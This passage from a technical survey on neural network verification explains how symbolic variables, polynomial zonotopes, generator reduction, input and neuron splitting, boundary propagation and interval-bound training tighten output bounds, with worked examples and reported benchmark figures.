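A verifier can limit the computation by giving new variables to only some of the neurons. In the example network, one new variable would be enough. If the verifier treats h2 as a new variable v, then s = h1 + v and d = h1 − v, so v cancels in y. The lines for h1 then give [−2, 4] even with forward bounds.

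*NeuroDiff* (Paulsen and Wang, 2020) uses such variables in a method that aims to prove that the outputs of two networks with the same structure, such as a classifier and a compressed copy, never differ by more than a given amount. The method bounds the difference between each pair of corresponding neurons, layer by layer. At selected unstable neurons, it replaces this difference with a new variable, which later layers treat like another input.

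They illustrate this with a network of two hidden layers and a copy with weights rounded to whole numbers:

| Method | Bounds on the difference between the outputs |
|---|---|
| Bound each network separately, then subtract | [−21.83, 21.12] |
| Track differences, with constants at unstable neurons | [−3.11, 2.56] |
| Track differences, with linear bounds | [−1.97, 1.42] |
| Linear bounds and one new variable | [−1.65, 1.18] |

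The single variable makes the final interval 17% narrower. More variables don't always help, because NeuroDiff allows the bounds of a new variable to contain only the original inputs. Before it creates a variable in the second layer, it has to replace any first-layer variables in that neuron's bounds with those variables' bounds, so errors from the first layer can no longer cancel through that neuron.

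NeuroDiff therefore adds variables for the earliest unstable neurons first, whose errors pass through the most layers. It limits the number of variables to N1 + N2/2 + N3/3 + …, where N_k is the number of unstable neurons in layer k.

Paulsen and Wang measured the effect on a digit classifier with four layers of 1,024 neurons. The figures are average bounds on the output difference after one pass, for two perturbation sizes given in greyscale units per pixel.

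| Perturbation | Neither technique | New variables | Linear bounds | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.59 | 0.43 | 0.42 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 3.80 | 3.77 | 2.39 | 1.30 |

At the larger perturbation, variables alone had almost no effect, but adding them to the linear bounds nearly halved the result, from 2.39 to 1.30. Paulsen and Wang observe that variables alone work well when much of the network is stable. The likely explanation is that the older method replaces expressions with constants at unstable neurons, which deletes the new variables before they can cancel, while linear bounds keep them. Similarly, carrying errors across a cut helps only if the ReLU rules after the cut preserve them.

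### Nonlinear dependence

Zonotopes, doubletons and NeuroDiff's variables all record linear dependence. A polynomial zonotope also allows products and powers of the symbols, such as e1·e2 or e1², so the set can be curved and non-convex. It represents errors as symbols like any others, whereas a Taylor model gathers them in a separate interval.

Trapiello and colleagues approximate the ReLU by a quadratic. On [−2, 2], their formula gives

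h1 = a²/4 + a/2 + 1/8 + e3/8.

The quadratic's error has a coefficient of 1/8, compared with 1/2 for the linear rule. The quadratic's error is provably at most 3/8 of the linear one whenever neither end of the input interval is more than twice as far from zero as the other.

Curved sets can exclude points that every convex set has to include. In the network from Mao and colleagues, the hidden values p = ReLU(t + 1) and q = ReLU(t) follow a bent path, and its convex hull contains the unreachable point (1, 1/2). For t in [−1, 1], the quadratic rule gives p = t + 1 and

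q = t²/2 + t/2 + 1/16 + e/16.

When p is 1, t is 0, so q is at most 1/8. The enclosure therefore excludes (1, 1/2), and the lower bound on the network's output rises from 0 to 0.75T, compared with a true minimum of T.

However, a polynomial is harder to turn into numerical bounds. In the example network, y = 2·h1 becomes a²/2 + a + 1/4 + e3/4, whose exact range is [−0.5, 4.5]. Finding that range requires minimising and maximising the polynomial. If the program instead substitutes x1 + x2 for a, multiplies out and evaluates each term with intervals, it gets [−3, 4.5]. This is wider than the zonotope's range of [−2, 4], even though the polynomial fits the ReLU better.

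The number of terms also grows when the program squares an expression that already contains many symbols. Trapiello and colleagues limit this growth by capping the degree or by replacing the less important terms with intervals.

### Merging symbols brings the wrapping back

At a cut through 4,096 neurons, each symbol can require 4,096 coefficients, so 10,000 unstable neurons before the cut can add about 41 million coefficients. Verifiers therefore reduce zonotopes by replacing some generators with fewer new ones, chosen so that the new zonotope contains the old one.

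The most common method for reducing the number of generators is Girard's. For a zonotope with n coordinates and a limit of ρn generators, it keeps (ρ − 1)n of them and encloses the rest in a box, which needs at most n generators. With ρ = 1, only the box remains. *RAZeR* (Krsmanović, Ladner and Finkbeiner, 2026) points out that repeated boxing causes the wrapping effect again.

Descriptions of the method differ on which generators it keeps. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* (2026) keeps the longest generators, a rule that Krsmanović and colleagues attribute to a variant by Combastel.

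A generator's length can be a poor guide to whether to keep it. In the example network, the zonotope for (s, d) has four generators: (1, 0) for x1, (0, 1) for x2, (1/2, 1/2) for e3 and (1/2, −1/2) for e4. Suppose the verifier is limited to three generators, so it keeps one and replaces the others with a box, which has two.

| Generator kept | Length | Range of y = s + d |
|---|---|---|
| x1 or x2 | 1 | [−3, 5] |
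| e3 | 0.71 | [−3, 5] |
| e4 | 0.71 | [−2, 4] |

Only e4 has entries that cancel in s + d, so only e4 is worth keeping. The longest-first rule would box it and lose as much as boxing the whole set. If the next layer computed s − d instead, e3 would be the one to keep.

Krsmanović and colleagues measure this loss in advance. If M is the matrix of the next layer, boxing the generator g costs

‖ |M||g| ‖ − ‖ Mg ‖,

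where the double bars stand for the sum of the absolute values of the entries. For y, M is the row (1, 1). The cost is 1 for e4 and 0 for the other three generators.

Another method, by Scott, absorbs surplus generators instead of enclosing them in a box. It picks n generators as a basis, writes each surplus generator as a combination of them, and lengthens the basis generators to cover it. With e3 and e4 as the basis, (1, 0) is their sum and (0, 1) is their difference. Absorbing both makes the basis generators three times as long. The result has two generators, (3/2, 3/2) and (3/2, −3/2), and still gives the range [−2, 4] for y. But the bounds on s widen from [−1, 3] to [−2, 4], and those on d from [−2, 2] to [−3, 3].

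A smaller reduced set can give a looser bound on y. The original zonotope has an area of 14, its box hull 16, and Scott's parallelogram 18. The box hull widens the bound on y by a third, while the larger parallelogram preserves it.

This limits what volume comparisons can show. *Robust explicit model predictive control for hybrid linear systems with parameter uncertainties* (2023) reports that Girard's method changed the volume of sets from a pendulum model by 0.67% on average and at most 2%. It concludes that the shape of the sets mattered more than the choice of method. *Linear Encodings for Polytope Containment Problems* (2019) instead searches for a reduced zonotope that minimises an upper bound on the largest distance between the old and new sets. This corresponds to δ_k in the error recurrence, but it still doesn't take the next layer into account.

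For each surplus generator, Krsmanović and colleagues' method, RAZeR, estimates whether boxing or absorbing it will add less over-approximation after the next step. They tested it on 11 nonlinear dynamical systems, each with four limits on the number of generators. They counted a run as failed if the sets grew out of control.

| Method | Runs completed, out of 44 |
|---|---|
| RAZeR | 44 |
| Girard | 43 |
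| Combastel | 39 |
| Boxing along principal axes | 18 |
| Scott | 9 |

Boxing along principal axes aligns the box with the main directions of the generators it replaces. *Orthogonal Transformations for Efficient Data-Driven Reachability Analysis* shows that this alignment minimises an upper bound on the new box's volume. The method's poor result here is another case in which a tighter enclosure at one step didn't produce tighter enclosures over many steps.

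Scott's method adds no error when the basis generators are at right angles to each other and the surplus generators are parallel to them. According to Krsmanović and colleagues, the error grows as the basis generators move away from right angles, and occasionally enclosing the set in a box restores those angles. RAZeR matched or beat the best of the four older methods in 82% of cases and took about 10% more time on average. But on the JET benchmark with the tightest limit, Scott's final set measured 0.028 and RAZeR's 0.159, while Girard's method failed.

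None of these systems was a neural network. A network might suit the approach well, because the verifier has the exact next weight matrix, while RAZeR has to predict the next step of a nonlinear system. But the weights change at every layer, so looking one layer ahead may miss cancellations in later layers.

Reduction can also remove the link to the inputs. After Scott's method has absorbed the generators of x1 and x2, the verifier can no longer subtract x1 from s symbolically in the second part of the example. It gets [−3, 5] for s − x1, where the full expressions give [0, 2]. If a skip connection crosses the cut, or the property involves the input, the verifier has to exempt the input symbols from merging. For a 32×32 colour image, it must keep up to 3,072 symbols at every cut.

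## What helps when dependencies cannot be carried across a cut?

Sometimes only a plain set can cross a cut, because the two parts run in separate programs, the symbols take too much memory, or a user wants to reuse the second proof for other inputs. A richer template or a better-placed cut can reduce the loss of precision. The verifier can also split the input set into small pieces or follow only its boundary, and a developer can train the network so that boxes stay tight.

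### Splitting the input set

In the rotation example, taking a new box after each of the eight turns multiplies the radius by 16, so the square of radius 1 ends up with an excess of 15. Suppose the verifier first divides each side of the square into m equal parts, which gives m² small squares of radius 1/m. Eight turns bring each small square back to its starting position, inside a computed box of radius 16/m. The centres of the outermost squares lie 1 − 1/m from the middle, so the boxes together reach out to

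1 − 1/m + 16/m = 1 + 15/m.

With m parts per side, the excess is 15/m. With 15 parts it falls to 1, but the verifier has to process 225 pieces instead of one square.

The excess here shrinks in proportion to the size of the pieces because every layer is linear. Errors from smooth activation functions can shrink faster. Albool and Shoukry (2026) show in *BernBRS* that, in networks with polynomial activations, halving a neuron's input interval divides the gap between its two bounding lines by about four. At a ReLU, the relaxation error disappears on every piece where the neuron is stable.

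Some inputs aren't worth splitting. Interval bound propagation gives s in the example network an upper bound of 4, although its true maximum is 2. Suppose the verifier divides the range of x2 into m equal parts. On a part where x2 lies in [p, q], h1 is at most 1 + q and h2 at most 1 − p, so

s ≤ 2 + (q − p) = 2 + 2/m.

Dividing the range of x1 doesn't lower the bound, because the part containing x1 = 1 still allows h1 = h2 = 2. The wrapping comes from x2, which enters the two hidden values with opposite signs.

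The verifier also has to split before the dependency is lost. If it boxes h1 and h2 first and then splits that box, one piece still contains the unreachable corner (2, 2), and the bound stays at 4. The verifier therefore needs the original input set and has to run the first part of the network again for every piece.

Splitting the range of each of n inputs into m parts gives m^n pieces. For a controller with six inputs, eight parts per input gives 262,144 pieces. Halving the range of each pixel in a 28×28 image gives 2^784 pieces, or about 10^236.

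### Choosing what to split

Branch and bound avoids most of these pieces because it splits only the cases the verifier can't yet prove. If the verifier splits on a neuron's on/off state instead of an input, neither case needs a relaxation of that neuron.

In the example network, separate triangles give s ≤ 3. If h2 is off, s equals h1 and is at most 2. If h2 is on, the bound is still 3, so the verifier splits on h1 as well. In both new cases s is at most 2, so three cases are enough for an exact bound.

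Splitting neurons removes relaxation errors, but it doesn't recover the dependencies that a box discards at a cut. If the verifier splits both neurons and then boxes s and d in each case, the case with both neurons on has s in [0, 2] and d in [−2, 2], so the lower bound on y = s + d is still −2. Splitting the inputs shrinks the sets that the verifier boxes. With m parts per side, plain boxes give y ≥ −4/m.

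The simplest rule for choosing an input is to halve the one with the widest range. *Closing the Loop* (2026) notes that this takes little compute but ignores how the network depends on each input. In the example network, the rule gives no reason to prefer x1 or x2. Other rules estimate how much each split would tighten the bound. Filtered smart branching, the default for splitting neurons in α,β-CROWN, shortlists splits using a rough estimate, then tries each one before choosing. *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* (2026) describes it as a search that looks one level ahead.

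Albool and Shoukry score inputs and neurons on the same scale. They first calculate how much each neuron's relaxation contributes to the gap between the output's bounds. Halving a neuron's interval removes about three quarters of its own contribution. Halving an input's range narrows the intervals of all neurons slightly. If n inputs have equal influence, this removes a fraction

1 − (1 − 1/(2n))²

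of the whole gap. That is 44% for two inputs but only 0.13% for 784. Halving the interval of a neuron that causes 1% of the gap removes 0.75%. Input splits therefore tend to win in low dimension and neuron splits in high dimension.

With many inputs, almost all of a neuron's values fall close to the middle of its interval, so halving the interval may leave nearly the whole input set in one half. Albool and Shoukry instead cut off both ends, four standard deviations from the mean. Doing this for p neurons one after another gives at most 2p + 1 cases, whereas splitting every neuron's interval into three independently would give 3^p. Each end piece holds only about 0.003% of the volume, but the verifier still has to check it.

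In *Learning to Split*, Swisa and Katz (2025) used reinforcement learning to train a program to choose which neurons to split in the verifier Marabou. The program learned first by imitating existing rules and then by trial and error, taking about two hours in total. They tested it on aircraft collision avoidance networks with a limit of one hour per problem, and counted unsolved problems as one hour in the averages.

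| Rule | Safety problems unsolved, out of 170 | Average time | Robustness problems unsolved, out of 2,970 | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | 23 | 693 s | 122 | 328 s |
| Polarity | 27 | 771 s | 144 | 349 s |
| BaBSR | 25 | 776 s | 176 | 377 s |
| Pseudo-Impact | 63 | 1,347 s | 563 | 750 s |

Polarity gives priority to splitting neurons whose interval is balanced around zero, BaBSR estimates how much a split would improve the bound, and Pseudo-Impact tracks the effect of earlier splits. The learned rule saved 10% and 6% of the time compared with the best fixed rule. The choice among the fixed rules made a larger difference. Pseudo-Impact was by far the slowest, although *Lookahead Branching for Neural Network Verification* calls it the state-of-the-art rule in Marabou.

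The order in which a verifier examines the cases can also affect how long verification takes. Zhang, Bandara and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees*, start with the cases most likely to contain a counterexample. On 690 problems, their method was up to 25 times faster than existing methods on handwritten digits and up to 80 times faster on CIFAR-10. It helped most when the property was false, since a single counterexample ends the search. To prove a true property, the verifier has to work through every case, whatever the order.

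### Following only the boundary of the input set

*Safety Verification for Neural Networks Based on Set-boundary Analysis* (Liang, Ren and colleagues, 2022) propagates only the boundary of the input set. The method requires the network to be a homeomorphism on the input set, meaning it is continuous and one-to-one, with a continuous inverse. Such a network maps the boundary of the input set exactly onto the boundary of the reachable set.

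If the permitted set is convex, checking the boundary of the reachable set is enough. A straight line through any reachable output eventually leaves the reachable set in both directions, each time through a boundary point. If the check succeeds, the permitted set contains both boundary points, so by convexity it also contains the output between them.

Liang and colleagues require the permitted set to be simply connected, a weaker condition than convexity, which means that every closed loop in the set can shrink to a point without leaving it. In three or more dimensions this isn't enough. The region between two concentric spheres is simply connected, but a network that returns its input unchanged can map the surface of a ball into that region and the ball's centre into the hole. This error doesn't affect their experiments, which use convex permitted sets.

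For the rotating square, following the four edges instead of the whole square reduces the excess from 15 to 8. The edge x1 = 1 has radius 0 in x1 and 1 in x2. The first turn puts it in a box with radius 1/√2 in both coordinates, and seven more turns increase this to 8. The centre of the edge returns to (1, 0), so the box extends to x1 = 9. If each edge is split into m pieces, the excess is 8/m, so the verifier needs 32 pieces in total, instead of 225, to reduce it to 1.

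An n-dimensional box has 2n faces, so splitting each side into m parts gives 2n·m^(n−1) pieces on the boundary, compared with m^n for the whole box. The boundary has fewer pieces only if m is larger than 2n. Splitting only the boundary reduces the dimension by one, which helps a great deal with two inputs but very little with 784.

### Which networks qualify, and what the boundary saves

To check the condition, Liang and colleagues compute the determinant of the Jacobian, the matrix of the outputs' derivatives with respect to the inputs. If interval arithmetic shows that the determinant is never zero on the input set, they conclude that the network is a homeomorphism. But a nonzero determinant guarantees only that the network is one-to-one near each point. For example, the map from (u, v) to (e^u cos v, e^u sin v) has determinant e^(2u), which is never zero, yet it gives the same output whenever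 v increases by 2π.

For convex permitted sets, the method is sound despite this gap. A nonzero determinant ensures that interior points of the input set map to interior points of the reachable set, so every boundary output comes from a boundary input. Some boundary inputs may map to the interior, but checking them does not affect soundness.

Liang, Ren and colleagues (2023), in *Verifying Safety of Neural Networks from Topological Perspectives*, build on this weaker requirement. They call for an open map, one that sends open sets to open sets. A network is an open map if

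- no layer has more neurons than the one before,
- every weight matrix has full rank, and
- every activation function is continuous and strictly increasing or strictly decreasing.

A verifier can check the ranks quickly, and nearly all the random matrices that Liang and colleagues generated passed. There can now be fewer outputs than inputs, as in most classifiers.

ReLU networks fail both tests, because the ReLU has no derivative at zero and isn't strictly increasing. The second failure doesn't matter when the permitted set is convex. If we give each ReLU a small slope t below zero, then for every positive t, all outputs lie in the convex hull of the outputs from the boundary, and this remains true in the limit as t goes to 0.

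A layer with more outputs than inputs is a more serious obstacle for a verifier that follows only the boundary of the input set. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) has one input and two hidden neurons, and it computes |x|. On [−1, 1], both boundary points give the output 1, so the verifier misses every output below 1.

No layer of the example network is wider than the one before it, so it is enough to propagate the boundary of the input set. But each edge of that boundary fixes only one input. On the edge x1 = 1, plain boxes still give s ≤ 4, because the wrapping comes from x2, which ranges over [−1, 1].

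The 2022 paper includes an example network with two inputs and five hidden neurons. With interval arithmetic, the verifier had to split the whole input set into 10,000 pieces to prove the property, but the boundary into only 400. The later paper uses tighter enclosures and reports running times. In each test, the verifier increased the number of pieces until it succeeded, and the times include the failed attempts.

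| Network | Inputs | Whole set: final pieces and time | Boundary: final pieces and time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural ODE, following a spiral | 2 | 49 pieces, 1,856 s | 16 pieces, 516 s |
| Sigmoid network, five hidden layers of 10 | 2 | 64 pieces, 306 s | 20 pieces, 86 s |
| Sigmoid network, five hidden layers of 5 | 3 | 8 pieces, 6.7 s | 6 pieces, 4.4 s |

A neural ODE defines how its state changes over time, which makes it invertible by design. With two inputs, the whole set and its boundary have the same number of pieces when each side is split into four parts. At that split, the boundary also becomes slightly faster to process, taking 94% and 96% as long as the whole set on the first two networks. With one part per side, it took nine and four times as long.

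Following the boundary helps less in higher dimensions. On random networks with 80 inputs, it made the output ranges of the zonotope verifier DeepZ only 2 to 6% narrower on average, and a box with 80 inputs has 160 faces to follow. Liang and colleagues state that their method reduces DeepZ's ranges by 25 to 40%, but the average reductions in their tables are 2 to 23%.

If a network isn't a homeomorphism on the whole input set, the verifier can leave out an interior region on which it is. In one test, this left 54% of the input set to analyze and reduced the total time from 47 seconds to 36, including 10 seconds to check the homeomorphism condition.

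The method also works after a cut. Liang and colleagues give the example of a network with layers of 2, 4, 3 and 2 values. Because the first layer increases the number of values, they propagate the whole input set through it and box the four hidden values. Liang and colleagues then propagate only the eight faces of that box, because the later layers only reduce the number of values. The output intervals became 5% and 10% narrower. The faces still contain hidden values that the first layer can't produce, so the excess already in the box remains.

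### Training the network so that boxes stay tight

A developer can also change the network itself through training. Interval bound propagation (IBP) training adds a loss for the worst output in the box that IBP computes to the usual training loss. This penalises wide boxes, even if the true outputs vary little.

The example network shows how this changes the weights. Suppose h2 enters s with weight t and d with weight −t. The output is still y = 2·h1 for every t, but boxes give

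−2t ≤ y ≤ 4 + 2t.

The ordinary training loss doesn't depend on t, because t doesn't affect the output. IBP training lowers t towards zero, where the bounds are exact. This removes contributions that cancel in the output but still widen the box.

Removing the dependencies is restrictive when the network needs weights of both signs. Boxes around two linear layers are exact only if no paths from the same input to the same output cancel, and Mao and colleagues show how much this restricts the combined map. If that map has no zero weights, any two outputs must respond in the same direction to every input, or in opposite directions to every input. Such a network can't output both x1 + x2 and x1 − x2. With ten inputs and ten outputs, a developer could freely choose only 19 of the 100 signs in the combined weight matrix.

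Mao and colleagues also prove, for linear networks, that a training step that reduces the extra loss from the box doesn't make the box relatively looser. The proof assumes that the weights have a smaller relative effect on the true radii than on the box radii. This is already close to the conclusion, so their experiments are better evidence. The next table shows results for a four-layer network on CIFAR-10, with changes of up to 2/255 in each colour value. The accuracies for COLT and IBP-R come from earlier publications.

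| Training method | Boxes too wide by a factor of | Accuracy on unmodified images | Correct and proved robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial examples only | 1,000 | 81.2% | not reported |
| COLT, without interval bounds | 110 | 78.4% | 60.7% |
| IBP-R, with a weak interval penalty | 30 | 78.2% | 62.0% |
| SABR, with smaller boxes | 5.5 | 75.6% | 57.7% |
| IBP | 1.2 | 63.0% | 51.3% |

During training, SABR propagates only a small box around an adversarial example. Its training loss can therefore miss the true worst case, but this doesn't affect the final proof, because a separate verifier checks the full perturbation set. Mao and colleagues found that the size of the propagated box largely determines how tight the bounds become.

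IBP gave the tightest boxes and the lowest accuracy. It also had the fewest images proved robust, because more precise verifiers can prove robustness without tight boxes. Tight boxes were more useful at the larger perturbation of 8/255, where IBP and SABR each had 31% of images proved robust, compared with 28% for IBP-R and 27% for COLT. But IBP's accuracy was only 42%, compared with 69% for adversarial training.

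Krukowski and colleagues varied the training radius from 0.0001 to 0.1 on a digit classifier with four hidden layers of 100 neurons. The largest radii brought interval bounds closest to those from affine arithmetic, but also made good accuracy harder to reach. For this reason, and because affine arithmetic works on any trained network, the researchers consider it the easier way to reduce wrapping. However, affine arithmetic isn't an option when only a box can cross the cut.

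Using tighter bounds during training doesn't generally produce better networks. *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers* (2026) attributes the preference for interval bounds in training to their favourable optimisation properties, and notes that verifiers use tighter bounds after training.

Recent work suggests that part of the reported progress came from tuning. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, searched for the best trade-offs between accuracy and proved robustness for each of four methods, with 300 trials per method and benchmark. At 2/255 on CIFAR-10, the 2020 method CROWN-IBP gained nearly six percentage points of accuracy over its best published results, but SABR and MTL-IBP, which adds an adversarial loss to the interval loss, still gave the best trade-offs. At 8/255, each of the four methods,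 including plain IBP, gave some of the best trade-offs, and the differences were modest.

Kaulen and colleagues tuned on the test images, as is common, to compare their results with earlier ones. When they tuned on separate images instead, every method did worse. Published figures therefore overstate how well these networks do on new images.

### What each remedy requires

Splitting inputs works on any network, but the verifier must have the original input set and be able to rerun the first part. If a supplier provides only a box of hidden values, an engineer who verifies the second part can't remove the unreachable points by splitting. If the second part never widens, the engineer can still reduce the excess added after the cut by following the faces of that box.

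An outside auditor of a finished image classifier can't use training, which requires control over the weights before deployment. The classifier also has too many inputs to split and usually some layers that widen. The auditor can split neurons to reduce relaxation errors, but has to choose a better cut or a richer template to reduce the loss at the cut.

A developer who controls training can combine the remedies. According to Mao and colleagues, only about 1% of neurons are unstable in the networks and perturbations that researchers typically study, so a verifier has few neurons to split. In tests by Kaulen and colleagues, cutting the time limit on CIFAR-10 from 1,000 to 100 seconds per image left the best trade-offs unchanged. For MTL-IBP at 2/255, the shorter limit reduced total verification time from 1,311 to 208 hours.
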